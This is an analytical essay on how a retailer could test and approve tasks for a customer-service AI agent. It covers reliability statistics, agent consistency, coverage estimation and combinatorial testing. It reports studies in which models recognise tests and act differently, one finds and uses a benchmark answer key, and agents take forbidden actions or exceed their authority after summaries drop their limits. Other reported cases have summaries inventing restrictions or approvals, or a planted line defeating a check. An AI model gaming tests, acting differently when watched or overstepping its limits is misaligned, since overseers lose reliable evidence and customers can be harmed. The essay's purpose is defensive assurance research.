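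Mouzouni tried the procedure on five public benchmarks. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a reliability level of 96.8% on questions that invite common misconceptions, 94.6% on school mathematics, 83.4% on academic multiple-choice questions, 75.4% on film recommendations and 69.9% on writing code. The answer sets were meant to contain a right answer at least 90% of the time. They met that target on the first two benchmarks but reached only 84%, 79% and 71% on the other three. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to questions that the model could not solve in any of 20 attempts, which made up 27% of the coding problems. In theory, the method returns an unlimited set of answers for these questions, which keeps the guarantee true but makes it useless.

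The procedure has serious limits when used for an approved list. One hundred checks can't produce a level above 100/101, about 99%, so certifying 99.9% would take at least 999 checks, all of them correct. The guarantee is also an average over the batches of questions the operator might have drawn. If a system's top answer is right exactly 90% of the time, about 43% of random batches of 50 questions would give it a level above 90%. The run-count formula requires more testing partly because it limits the risk of being misled by a lucky batch.

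The level also applies to the most frequent of 10 answers, whereas a support agent normally acts on its first answer. On the school mathematics questions, GPT-4.1's error rate was 6.4% with one answer and 4.6% with the most frequent of 10. Choosing the most frequent answer doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, because more samples only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers whether an answer is acceptable, not how much damage an unacceptable one does. An agent that gives 5% of customers a delivery date one day too early could get the same level as one that sends 5% of refunds to strangers. Mouzouni tested only single answers to single questions, with no conversations or tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents that act. The procedure could help the retailer decide whether to list a task such as "explain the returns policy".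 For refunds, the retailer would also need to include the payment cap and other limits in the entry.

### Repeating and varying the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, is the fullest study of how agents vary from one run to the next. They evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers who want refunds, cancellations or changes to a booking, which is close to the retailer's situation. They removed its faulty tasks, which left 26.

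They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also ran it with five rewordings of the instructions, with changes to the format of the tools and data, and with a 20% chance of artificial faults such as failed tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
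| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

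A task's outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is designed to exclude accuracy. For an approved list, consistent failure is fairly harmless, since testers will notice it and leave the task out. A task that the agent completes four times out of five is more dangerous because it can pass a short test.

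Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to reach a solution. The retailer therefore can't assume that a newer or stronger model will behave more predictably on its 40 tasks.

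Most models handled tool faults and format changes well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This is a problem for the retailer, whose customers phrase the same request in different ways. "I sent the kettle back and want my money" and "Kettle returned, please refund" should lead to the same payment, and the tests should include both kinds of message in the proportions customers use.

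The agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates in newer models. But on GAIA, it didn't become noticeably better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and in some recent models it became worse. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing, because an operator that lets an agent proceed whenever it claims to be confident needs to be able to tell those tasks apart.

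The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score 0.99. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that a good average should not make up for a failed safety test.

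Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The study used one software setup per benchmark and a language model to judge violations, so other setups might give different results. Five runs are also far too few to approve a task, because an agent that succeeds in all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. These metrics are most useful for finding which kinds of variation affect an agent, so that the retailer can include those variations in the longer test.

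### Where testing runs out

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures should be rare enough that engineers expect none over the working life of all aircraft of a given type, which requires a rate of about one per billion hours. If engineers test a system for $n$ hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance that it survives another $n$ hours is only about 50%. Supporting the required rate would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

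By the same reasoning, if the retailer thought every failure rate was equally likely before the test, then after 2,995 correct refunds the chance that the next 2,995 are all correct is about 50%. At 150 refunds a day, the retailer would process those next 2,995 in about 20 days. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, because a failure rate below 0.1% can still produce a failure or two in 2,995 refunds.

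Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by examining how they designed and built the system, which gives them reasons to believe it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the engineers are 95% confident it has none, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ hours without failure likely. This result comes from a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers can also begin with a small fleet and a short period. If they need 100,000 safe hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and experience from that year supports the claim for the next. Early passengers face a somewhat higher risk, which the engineers have already judged acceptable.

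None of this is available for a large language model, because nobody can inspect its internal workings closely enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs. Engineers can build these guards by conventional methods and understand them fully. The payment system's £50 ceiling is one such guard.

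Entering a refund requires less assurance than flying an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak" assurance for failure rates of around one in 1,000, "modest" for one in a million and "strong" for one in a billion, but warn that the rate a given use requires depends on the harm and on how many systems are running. Weak assurance is enough for refund entries. If at most 0.1% of the retailer's 150 daily refunds go wrong and each error costs at most £50, the expected loss is no more than £7.50 a day. A test of 2,995 successful runs can support that 0.1% limit. For allergy advice, a limit of one in a million might be reasonable, but supporting it would take about three million successful runs, which is another reason to keep that task off the list.

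I find this reply convincing for tasks where something other than the model actually caps the losses. But it reduces only the number of test runs needed. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a valid test is very demanding even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, because the cases still have to match real use and the graders have to be right.

### When the model recognises the test

A more basic problem is that the agent may behave differently in a test than with customers. It might recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and follow the rules more carefully than usual. It might also become careless if it recognises that the refunds in a simulation involve no real money.

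Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC here is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the study doesn't measure how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or how often they act on it.

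Other evidence comes from models that were not asked whether they were being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that one of its 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several later measurements. Anthropic researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one safety evaluation. Models may therefore recognise tests more often than they mention them.

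Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark from the style of its questions, found the answer key and used it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect probably depends on the model and the task. A model that is hiding something has good reason to behave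 well in a test, but a model has little reason to read order numbers correctly in a test and then misread them when dealing with real customers.

More runs of the same test don't solve this problem. Suppose the agent fails 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time with customers. After 3,000 test runs, the retailer's estimate of the failure rate would be near 0.1%. Three million runs would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it any closer to the 2% rate for customers.

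Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as $P_T - P_D$, where $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour in tests and $P_D$ is the rate in real use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the real rate is $5\% - (-20\%) = 25\%$, well over the limit. They also prove that mixing test-like and realistic cases does not help if the operator looks only at the average. A model that misbehaves in every realistic case and no test-like case averages 50% over an equal mixture, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

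The operator has to compare the two settings separately. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust them during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which such an adjustment made a model act as it did with real users, even though researchers had trained it to behave differently in tests. A retailer that rents its model over the internet usually can't make such adjustments.

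The retailer does have an advantage over a laboratory testing an unreleased model, because its agent already handles refunds every day. Staff can pick completed refunds at random and check them against the order and payment records, without giving the agent any sign of an audit. If 149 such refunds, about one day's worth, contain no errors, the retailer can rule out a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. The audit covers the agent's behaviour under its normal tools and instructions, so the retailer still has to test the restricted version. So small a sample would also probably miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, such as when it finds a way to send money to an outsider.

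## Testing sequences and combinations of approved tasks

Even perfect tests of each individual task would miss some problems, because customers often ask for several things in one conversation. One task can change the conditions that the next task's test relied on.

Suppose the retailer's list includes these three entries:

- Change the address on a signed-in account.
- Look up an order and report its status.
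- If the original card has expired, refund a returned item by posting a cheque to the address on the account.

Even if each task on the list passes its 2,995 test runs, a sequence of those tasks can send a refund to the wrong person. A thief could get into another customer's account, change the address to his own, look through the orders for a returned item bought with a card that has since expired, and ask for the refund. The agent would record the new address correctly, describe the order accurately, and post a cheque for the right amount to the address on the account, which is now the thief's. It can also happen innocently, since a mother who changes her address to send her son a present could accidentally send him her refund as well.

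The refund testers had assumed that the address on the account belonged to the buyer, as it did in every test case. Tasks can also interfere with each other by passing information along. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but the salary data should have stayed inside the company. Small effects can also add up. A customer whose £45 kettle arrives broken might receive a £45 refund, a £45 replacement and a £10 voucher, each within the limits of its own entry on the list.

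OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an agent's steps can each be acceptable on their own but unacceptable in combination. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a similar result from an automated search for security flaws in 20 open-source agent applications. Of the 365 flaws that researchers confirmed, 302 (82.7%) appeared only when an agent used several tools. This high share is not surprising, because the applications had 998 tools in total and far more combinations of them. It also doesn't measure how often such flaws cause harm in ordinary use.

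### The cost of testing every sequence

Forty tasks give 40³ = 64,000 ordered triples, including those that repeat a task. Testing each triple 2,995 times takes 191,680,000 runs, or 575,040,000 requests, because each run contains three tasks. The retailer's customers make 8,000 approved requests a day and would need about 197 years to make that many. The 2,560,000 sequences of four tasks would still be untested.

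A method that takes less testing is to treat each whole conversation as one run and draw conversations at random from the retailer's records. By the run-count formula, 2,995 conversations without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.1% per conversation. But this rate is an average over common and rare sequences. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an address change followed by a cheque refund, the sample has a 74% chance of containing none. Thieves also choose their sequences deliberately, so a sequence that is rare in the records may become common once somebody discovers that it pays.

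### How agents lose their limits during long work

A long session can also change the instructions the agent works from. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the surrounding software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent continues without it.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 1,800 simulated runs across 16 kinds of work, including email, cloud computing and customer refunds. Every job was legitimate, and the agent always had a permitted way to proceed. The researchers varied whether the job was urgent, whether a summary dropped the agent's limits partway through, and whether the agent had a tool that would break those limits. They counted a loss of control only when an unauthorised action took effect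 in the simulation.

The first 1,200 runs covered six kinds of work. The table gives the rate of loss of control, with 300 runs behind each figure:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits dropped | 0% | 55% |

Urgency raised the overall rate by only 3.2 percentage points. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs across ten new kinds of work, all with urgency, dropped limits and a forbidden action available. The rate was 48% for customer refunds, and ranged from 30% to 92% between models. When the researchers repeated those runs with the limits intact, no agent lost control, which puts the rate for those jobs below about 1.2% at 95% confidence. But agents do sometimes break limits they can still see, as they did in the first experiment, where the rate was 9.33%.

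In one job, the operator asked the agent to prepare to restore an earlier version of failed software, but to wait for the release owner's approval if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The summary of the job included the goal and mentioned that a direct restoration was possible, but it omitted the instruction to wait, and the agent changed the live system. When the summary included that instruction, the same model asked for approval.

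In four of the ten new kinds of work, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary omitted their limits and in none when it preserved them, so compaction isn't dangerous in itself. These four had the highest failure rates of the ten, so 87% overstates the usual effect of omitting limits.

Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits, so their rates don't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, had seven models write their own summaries under tight word limits. With the rules in full view, no model broke one. After one round of summarising, the models broke them in 30% of runs, and after four rounds the rate reached 78%. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, which models often follow without being told. An approved list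 consists mostly of organisation-specific rules, so a retailer that let its agent summarise the list would be relying on the kind of rule that summarising affected most.

A summary can also contain a restriction or permission that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small models simulated office jobs and kept a separate ledger of what each job allowed. Partway through each job, the model wrote a summary for a successor, usually a fresh copy of the same model, that was given neither the earlier work nor the user's original request. On jobs that Chu had not used in developing the study, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction with no basis in the ledger. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged,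 so the true rates could be higher.

False authorisations are more dangerous because the successor may act on them. In one job, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary said it still applied. Chu restored such jobs to the moment of the summary and reran them with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu decided to pool the 120 runs only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

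The evidence on false restrictions is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference that was not statistically significant. A follow-up found a significant effect, but it depended heavily on a few types of job.

Replacing one vague sentence in the agents' instructions prevented many of the false restrictions. Chu changed "Some actions need approval" to a statement that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. False restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development jobs and from 1.8% to 0.3% on held-back jobs, while agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence works only if the written rules name every required approval, which a well-written approved list should do.

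The models were small and the jobs were artificial, but Chu also cites reports from OpenAI of similar summaries that appeared while it was training its own models. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented.

### Making each task independent again

The retailer can avoid summaries by clearing the conversation after every task. The agent then starts each task as it did in testing, with the entry's instructions and no leftover information. The software should also remove the previous task's tools, since agents in Ying and colleagues' experiments never lost control when no forbidden action was available. However, a customer whose request spans two tasks may have to explain the second one from the beginning.

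However, clearing the conversation doesn't change the retailer's database, so the thief's address is still on the account when he asks for the refund, whether in the same chat or the following week. The retailer therefore also has to separate entries that share data. To find them, it can list what each entry reads and changes, then look for entries that read something another entry can change. Both tasks could stay on the list if the cheque refund used the address recorded when the customer placed the order, but customers who had moved since then would need help from staff.

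If a task starts with an empty conversation and depends on no record that another task can change, the tasks before it should not affect its result, and the evidence from testing it alone should still apply. Complete separation is rarely possible, though, because some sharing is deliberate. For example, a refund task has to check for earlier refunds.

Partial separation still reduces the testing. Suppose the 40 entries form ten groups of four, and only entries in the same group share data. The triples that need testing fall from 64,000 to 10 × 4³ = 640, which would take 1,916,800 runs. That is 1% of the original number but still too many for most retailers. They would have to test the most harmful combinations first or split the groups further.

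Software can enforce part of this separation. Jiang and colleagues' ChainCaps system labels each piece of data with the places it may go. When an agent combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go. For example, if salaries may appear only on screen, the agent can display a summary that mixes salaries with public news but can't email it. In tests with five models, ChainCaps cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed 96–100% of legitimate tasks.

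ChainCaps can't determine which earlier text influenced a new message, so it treats all of it as an influence, and restrictions build up as a session continues. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate cases. Clearing the accumulated restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%. ChainCaps also relies on people to describe each tool and data source accurately. In one comparison, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions.

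### Limits on the whole session

If some tasks have to share a conversation, the retailer can cap the number of tasks per conversation. A cap of two still leaves 1,600 ordered pairs, which would take 4,792,000 runs to test, so a cap alone doesn't make complete testing practical. The cap's main advantage is that a short session may never need compaction.

A cap may also help when no summary is involved. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows, while instructions to do something tend to last. The proposed explanation is that an agent following a positive instruction leaves fresh examples of it in its own replies, whereas by turn 25 a prohibition from turn 2 has to compete with 23 turns of later text. Chen found no such weakening in one model over about 5,900 tokens (word fragments)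 without compaction, so the effect probably depends on the model and the length. A cap also means that staff have to take over longer cases, and it does little against the thief unless it applies to the account, since he can open another chat.

For sessions that do need summaries, the software can restate the limits from a fixed record. Chen kept the rules outside the text being summarised and inserted them word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models, and the method used about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. But when a recent message falsely claimed that the operator had cancelled the rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs, or 10% when the inserted text said that no message could override it. The retailer should therefore accept changes to the limits only through a channel that customers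 and the agent can't write to.

Restating the true permissions also doesn't reliably correct a false approval already in the summary. When Chu planted one, successors took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs, and adding the true permissions at the end reduced this only to 42. Restating limits gives the agent the same rules it had in testing, but the rest of the conversation still differs, so the per-task results don't fully apply. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even on single tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

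The strongest protection for tasks that must share data is an invariant, a rule that must hold whatever order the tasks run in. "Never post a cheque to an address changed in the past 30 days" would stop the thief if he asked for the refund within that time. "Never give a customer more than the price of an item in refunds, replacements and vouchers combined" would prevent the £100 payout on the kettle. An invariant limits the damage from sequences that nobody has tested, but it doesn't show that one task will work correctly after another, so the results of testing each task alone still can't be relied on for sequences.

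Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system that checks each proposed action against the agent's earlier actions and the current records. Their rules for retail tasks required the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund rule in its instructions but still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to PayPal when the simulated customer asked for it.

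Without the system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.04% of ordinary retail tasks and GPT-5 in 91.88%. With it, both reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks. On an open-weight model, the checks made ordinary tasks take about 44% longer. The 100% measures compliance with the rules the researchers had written, so it doesn't show whether the system would stop a harmful sequence that no rule covers.

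General-purpose rules are less work to write but can block too much. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five such rules to recorded agent runs, including one against destructive actions without earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the rules flagged almost any action of a risky type.

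To enforce the 30-day address rule, the retailer would need a log of when each address changed and would have to protect it from tampering. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, one planted line of text defeated a simple check on the source of payment details in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them prevented this without flagging any more harmless runs.

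## Measuring how much of real demand the list covers

Even if the agent does all 40 approved tasks well, the list doesn't help customers who need something else. The retailer's list covers 80% of requests, but other measures of coverage give very different figures.

Suppose one day's log of 10,000 requests contains 800 kinds of request, including the 40 approved tasks, and those 40 account for 8,000 of the requests. The list then covers 80% of the requests but only 40/800 = 5% of the kinds. If 600 of the kinds appear only once, a list of just those 600 would cover 75% of the kinds but only 6% of the day's requests.

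Coverage by stakes weights each request by the harm that follows if nobody deals with it that day. Suppose an unanswered request on the list costs the customer £1 on average. Of the off-list requests, 50 come from customers whose accounts a thief is using and cost £400 each, while the rest cost £2 on average. The listed requests then account for £8,000 of the £31,900 in potential harm, or 25%. The retailer may have good reasons for leaving stolen accounts off the list, since the agent's mistakes there would be costly too. But a manager who looked only at the 80% figure would probably assign too few staff to fraud.

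Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a similar weighting for machine learning systems in general. Their measure adds up the probabilities of all the conditions that have fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data. The risk-weighted version also multiplies each probability by a weight for how much an error would matter:

$$B_n^*(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\, w(x)\, \mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

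Here $P(x)$ is the probability of condition $x$, $w(x)$ is its weight, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in a sample of $n$. In one of their examples, a wristband that recognises its wearer's activity needs 150 examples of each activity. Walking makes up 18.3% of the data but adds nothing to the total, because it already has 307 examples. Forward and backward falls make up only 7.3% each, but they have too few examples and the highest weight, so they add more than climbing or descending stairs. The weights are illustrative, and an operator would have to choose its own.

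Pal and colleagues also calculate a system's overall accuracy by multiplying its accuracy on well-supported conditions by their share of demand, doing the same for the remaining conditions, and adding the two results. The same calculation gave the 108 failures a day in the retailer's full service. The paper calls the total a ceiling on accuracy, but to calculate it an operator needs to know the system's accuracy on conditions with little data, where accuracy is hardest to measure.

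### Estimating what nobody has asked yet

An operator can estimate how often it will receive kinds of requests it has never seen, even though it can't assign a weight to each kind. Alan Turing worked out the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. McAllester and Schapire write in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Enigma operators took part of each key from a book of three-letter sequences and tended to open the book at the same places. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the codebreakers had already seen the next key.

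For the retailer, the equivalent quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next request is of a kind absent from the log. Suppose requests are independent and a request is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$. The probability that kind $i$ is absent from a log of $n$ requests and then comes next is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected missing mass $M_0$:

$$E[M_0] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

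Kind $i$ appears exactly once in the log with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, since its one appearance could be at any of $n$ positions. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term. This factor is close to 1 for a rare kind, and a common kind adds almost nothing to either sum because it is almost certain to appear more than once. The retailer can therefore use $f_1/n$ to estimate the missing mass. McAllester and Schapire show that this estimate is too high on average, but by no more than $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 requests.

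Informally, this works because a request the retailer picks at random from the log is in much the same position as the next one to arrive. The chance that the picked request is the only one of its kind in the log is exactly $f_1/n$.

With 600 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 600/10,000 = 6%. The 20% of requests outside the list is therefore made up of about 14% that the retailer knows about but hasn't approved, and 6% that it has never seen. The retailer can brief staff in advance on the 14%, but for the 6% it can only keep enough experienced people free. The estimate doesn't show what the unseen requests will be about, so the retailer can't tell from it whether a day's unseen requests will all be harmless or include a product catching fire.

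Statisticians call the other 94% the sample's "coverage", meaning the share of future demand that belongs to kinds in the log. The term can cause confusion because this share includes kinds the retailer has not approved.

### How far to trust the 6%

The log is only a sample, so the true missing mass could be higher than 6%. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

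$$M_0 \leq \frac{f_1}{n} + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the second term is 9.2 percentage points, so the missing mass is at most 15.2%. If it were that high, most of the retailer's off-list requests would be of kinds it had never seen. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 requests, or 85 days of traffic.

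The margin is wide because the bound holds for any sample size and any pattern of demand. Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, proved that in large samples the error of the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution under very general conditions, which allows much narrower intervals. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing’s Estimator*, compared several of them in simulations. One version also uses $f_2$, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice, and at 95% confidence the interval is

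$$\frac{f_1}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n}$$

If 80 kinds appear twice in the retailer's log, the interval runs from 5.5% to 6.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest using a different interval when the square root is below 2, but here it is about 28. The narrow interval is probably good enough for planning staffing. In a safety case, I would use the 15.2%, because it doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation.

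Both intervals measure error in percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* is more pessimistic about relative error.

 

The 2014 paper points out that, however large the sample, no estimator keeps the ratio of the estimate to the true value close to 1 for every possible pattern of demand. If the true missing mass were 0.01% and the estimate 0.03%, the error would be only 0.02 percentage points, but the retailer would expect three times as many unseen requests as it should. Such relative errors matter most when the missing mass is small and the unseen requests are dangerous.

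All these results also assume that requests are independent. If a customer with an unusual problem writes in three times, that kind of request is counted three times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. The retailer can reduce this error by counting each customer's problem once and sampling from several weeks of requests.

### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the retailer sorts its requests, even if the customers and their problems are the same. If it used 20 broad subjects such as "delivery" and "returns", every subject would appear many times in the log, and the missing mass would be about 0%. If it treated every distinct wording as a separate kind, perhaps 9,500 of the 10,000 messages would be unique, and the missing mass would be 95%.

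*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) deals with this problem when estimating how much new material a language model could still produce. Its sorting method counts some paraphrases as separate items, which inflates the number of items that appear only once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds on novelty.

Pal and colleagues show the same effect in sensor recordings of two people doing everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The recordings stayed the same, but each refinement increased the share of demand with too little data.

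They also report that about 95% of demand fell in states with fewer than five examples, both in a more finely sorted set of wristband recordings and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. I think it is weak evidence, because they chose how finely to sort the recordings, and at most 55 diagnoses could have five or more examples among 275 admissions. They also calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any state that never appeared.

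The retailer can treat two requests as different kinds if its rule for writing entries on the approved list would give them separate entries. "Where's my parcel?" and "Has my order shipped yet?" then count as one kind, while refunds to a bank card and to a gift card count as two. The retailer should settle the rule before counting, because otherwise a manager who wants a lower figure can get one by merging categories.

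### Why each further entry adds less

The retailer could try to raise its coverage by approving more tasks. How much this would help depends on how often each kind will come up in future, and for rare kinds the log is misleading. The 600 kinds that appeared once made up 6% of the log, but many of them appeared only by chance and may not return for months. By the same reasoning as before, Chang and colleagues estimate their share of future requests as $2f_2/n$. With 80 kinds that appeared twice, this comes to 1.6%.

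| Kinds of request | Number of kinds | Estimated share of future requests | Average gain per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tasks | 40 | 80% | 2 points |
| Other kinds that appeared at least twice | 160 | 12.4% | 0.08 points |
| Kinds that appeared once | 600 | 1.6% | 0.003 points |
| Kinds that never appeared | Unknown | 6% | None, since nobody can write the entry |

Demand like this has a heavy tail, meaning that a few kinds of task are very common and many rare kinds together make up a substantial share. Expanding the list from 40 entries to 200 would raise coverage from 80% to 92.4%. Adding another 600 would raise it only to 94% and, at 2,995 test runs per entry, would take 1,797,000 more runs.

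Rare tasks are also harder to test well. Customers send 2,995 real refund messages in about 20 days, but if a request comes up only once a day, collecting that many would take more than eight years. Testers would have to write most of the messages for it themselves.

A longer log reduces the missing mass only slowly. Suppose the number of kinds in the log grows in proportion to $n^{3/4}$, a pattern that fits the retailer's figures. The missing mass, which is the rate at which new kinds turn up, is then 0.75 × 800/10,000 = 6% after 10,000 requests. Halving it to 3% would take 160,000 requests, 16 times as many, and the log would then contain 6,400 kinds.

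Once the list covers the common tasks, volume is therefore a poor reason to add an entry. Handling stolen accounts, at 50 requests a day, would add only half a percentage point to coverage by volume but 63 points to coverage by stakes. If the retailer can safely handle part of that task, such as by freezing an account until staff can review it, it should do so before adding hundreds of rare requests.

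### New combinations inside an entry

A request can fall clearly within an approved entry and still be unlike anything in its tests. Suppose testers identify eight ways that requests under the refund entry can vary, such as message language, message length, product type and number of items in the order. If each has four possible values, there are $4^8$ = 65,536 combinations.

Testers can cover pairs of values instead. The eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 448 value pairs. One test includes 28 of these, so about two dozen well-chosen tests are enough to include them all. A set of tests that includes every combination of a given size is called a covering array.

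The case for this shortcut comes from studies of how software fails. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. All or nearly all involve at most six. NIST therefore considers testing every combination of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", while warning that it can't guarantee finding every defect. The cost rises quickly with the size of the combinations:

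| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Fewest tests possible in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 448 | 16 |
| Every three | 3,584 | 64 |
| Every four | 17,920 | 256 |
| Every six | 114,688 | 4,096 |
| All eight | 65,536 | 65,536 |

If the agent misreads every Polish message about an order with a discount code, a pairwise set will include that pair and give the testers a chance to catch the fault. If the fault occurs only when the order also contains several items, the testers might miss it. Any three conditions have 64 combinations of values, and 24 tests can include at most 24 of them. Four conditions have 256 combinations, and the same tests can still include at most 24. This is why LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* recommends covering combinations of four or more conditions in complex applications.

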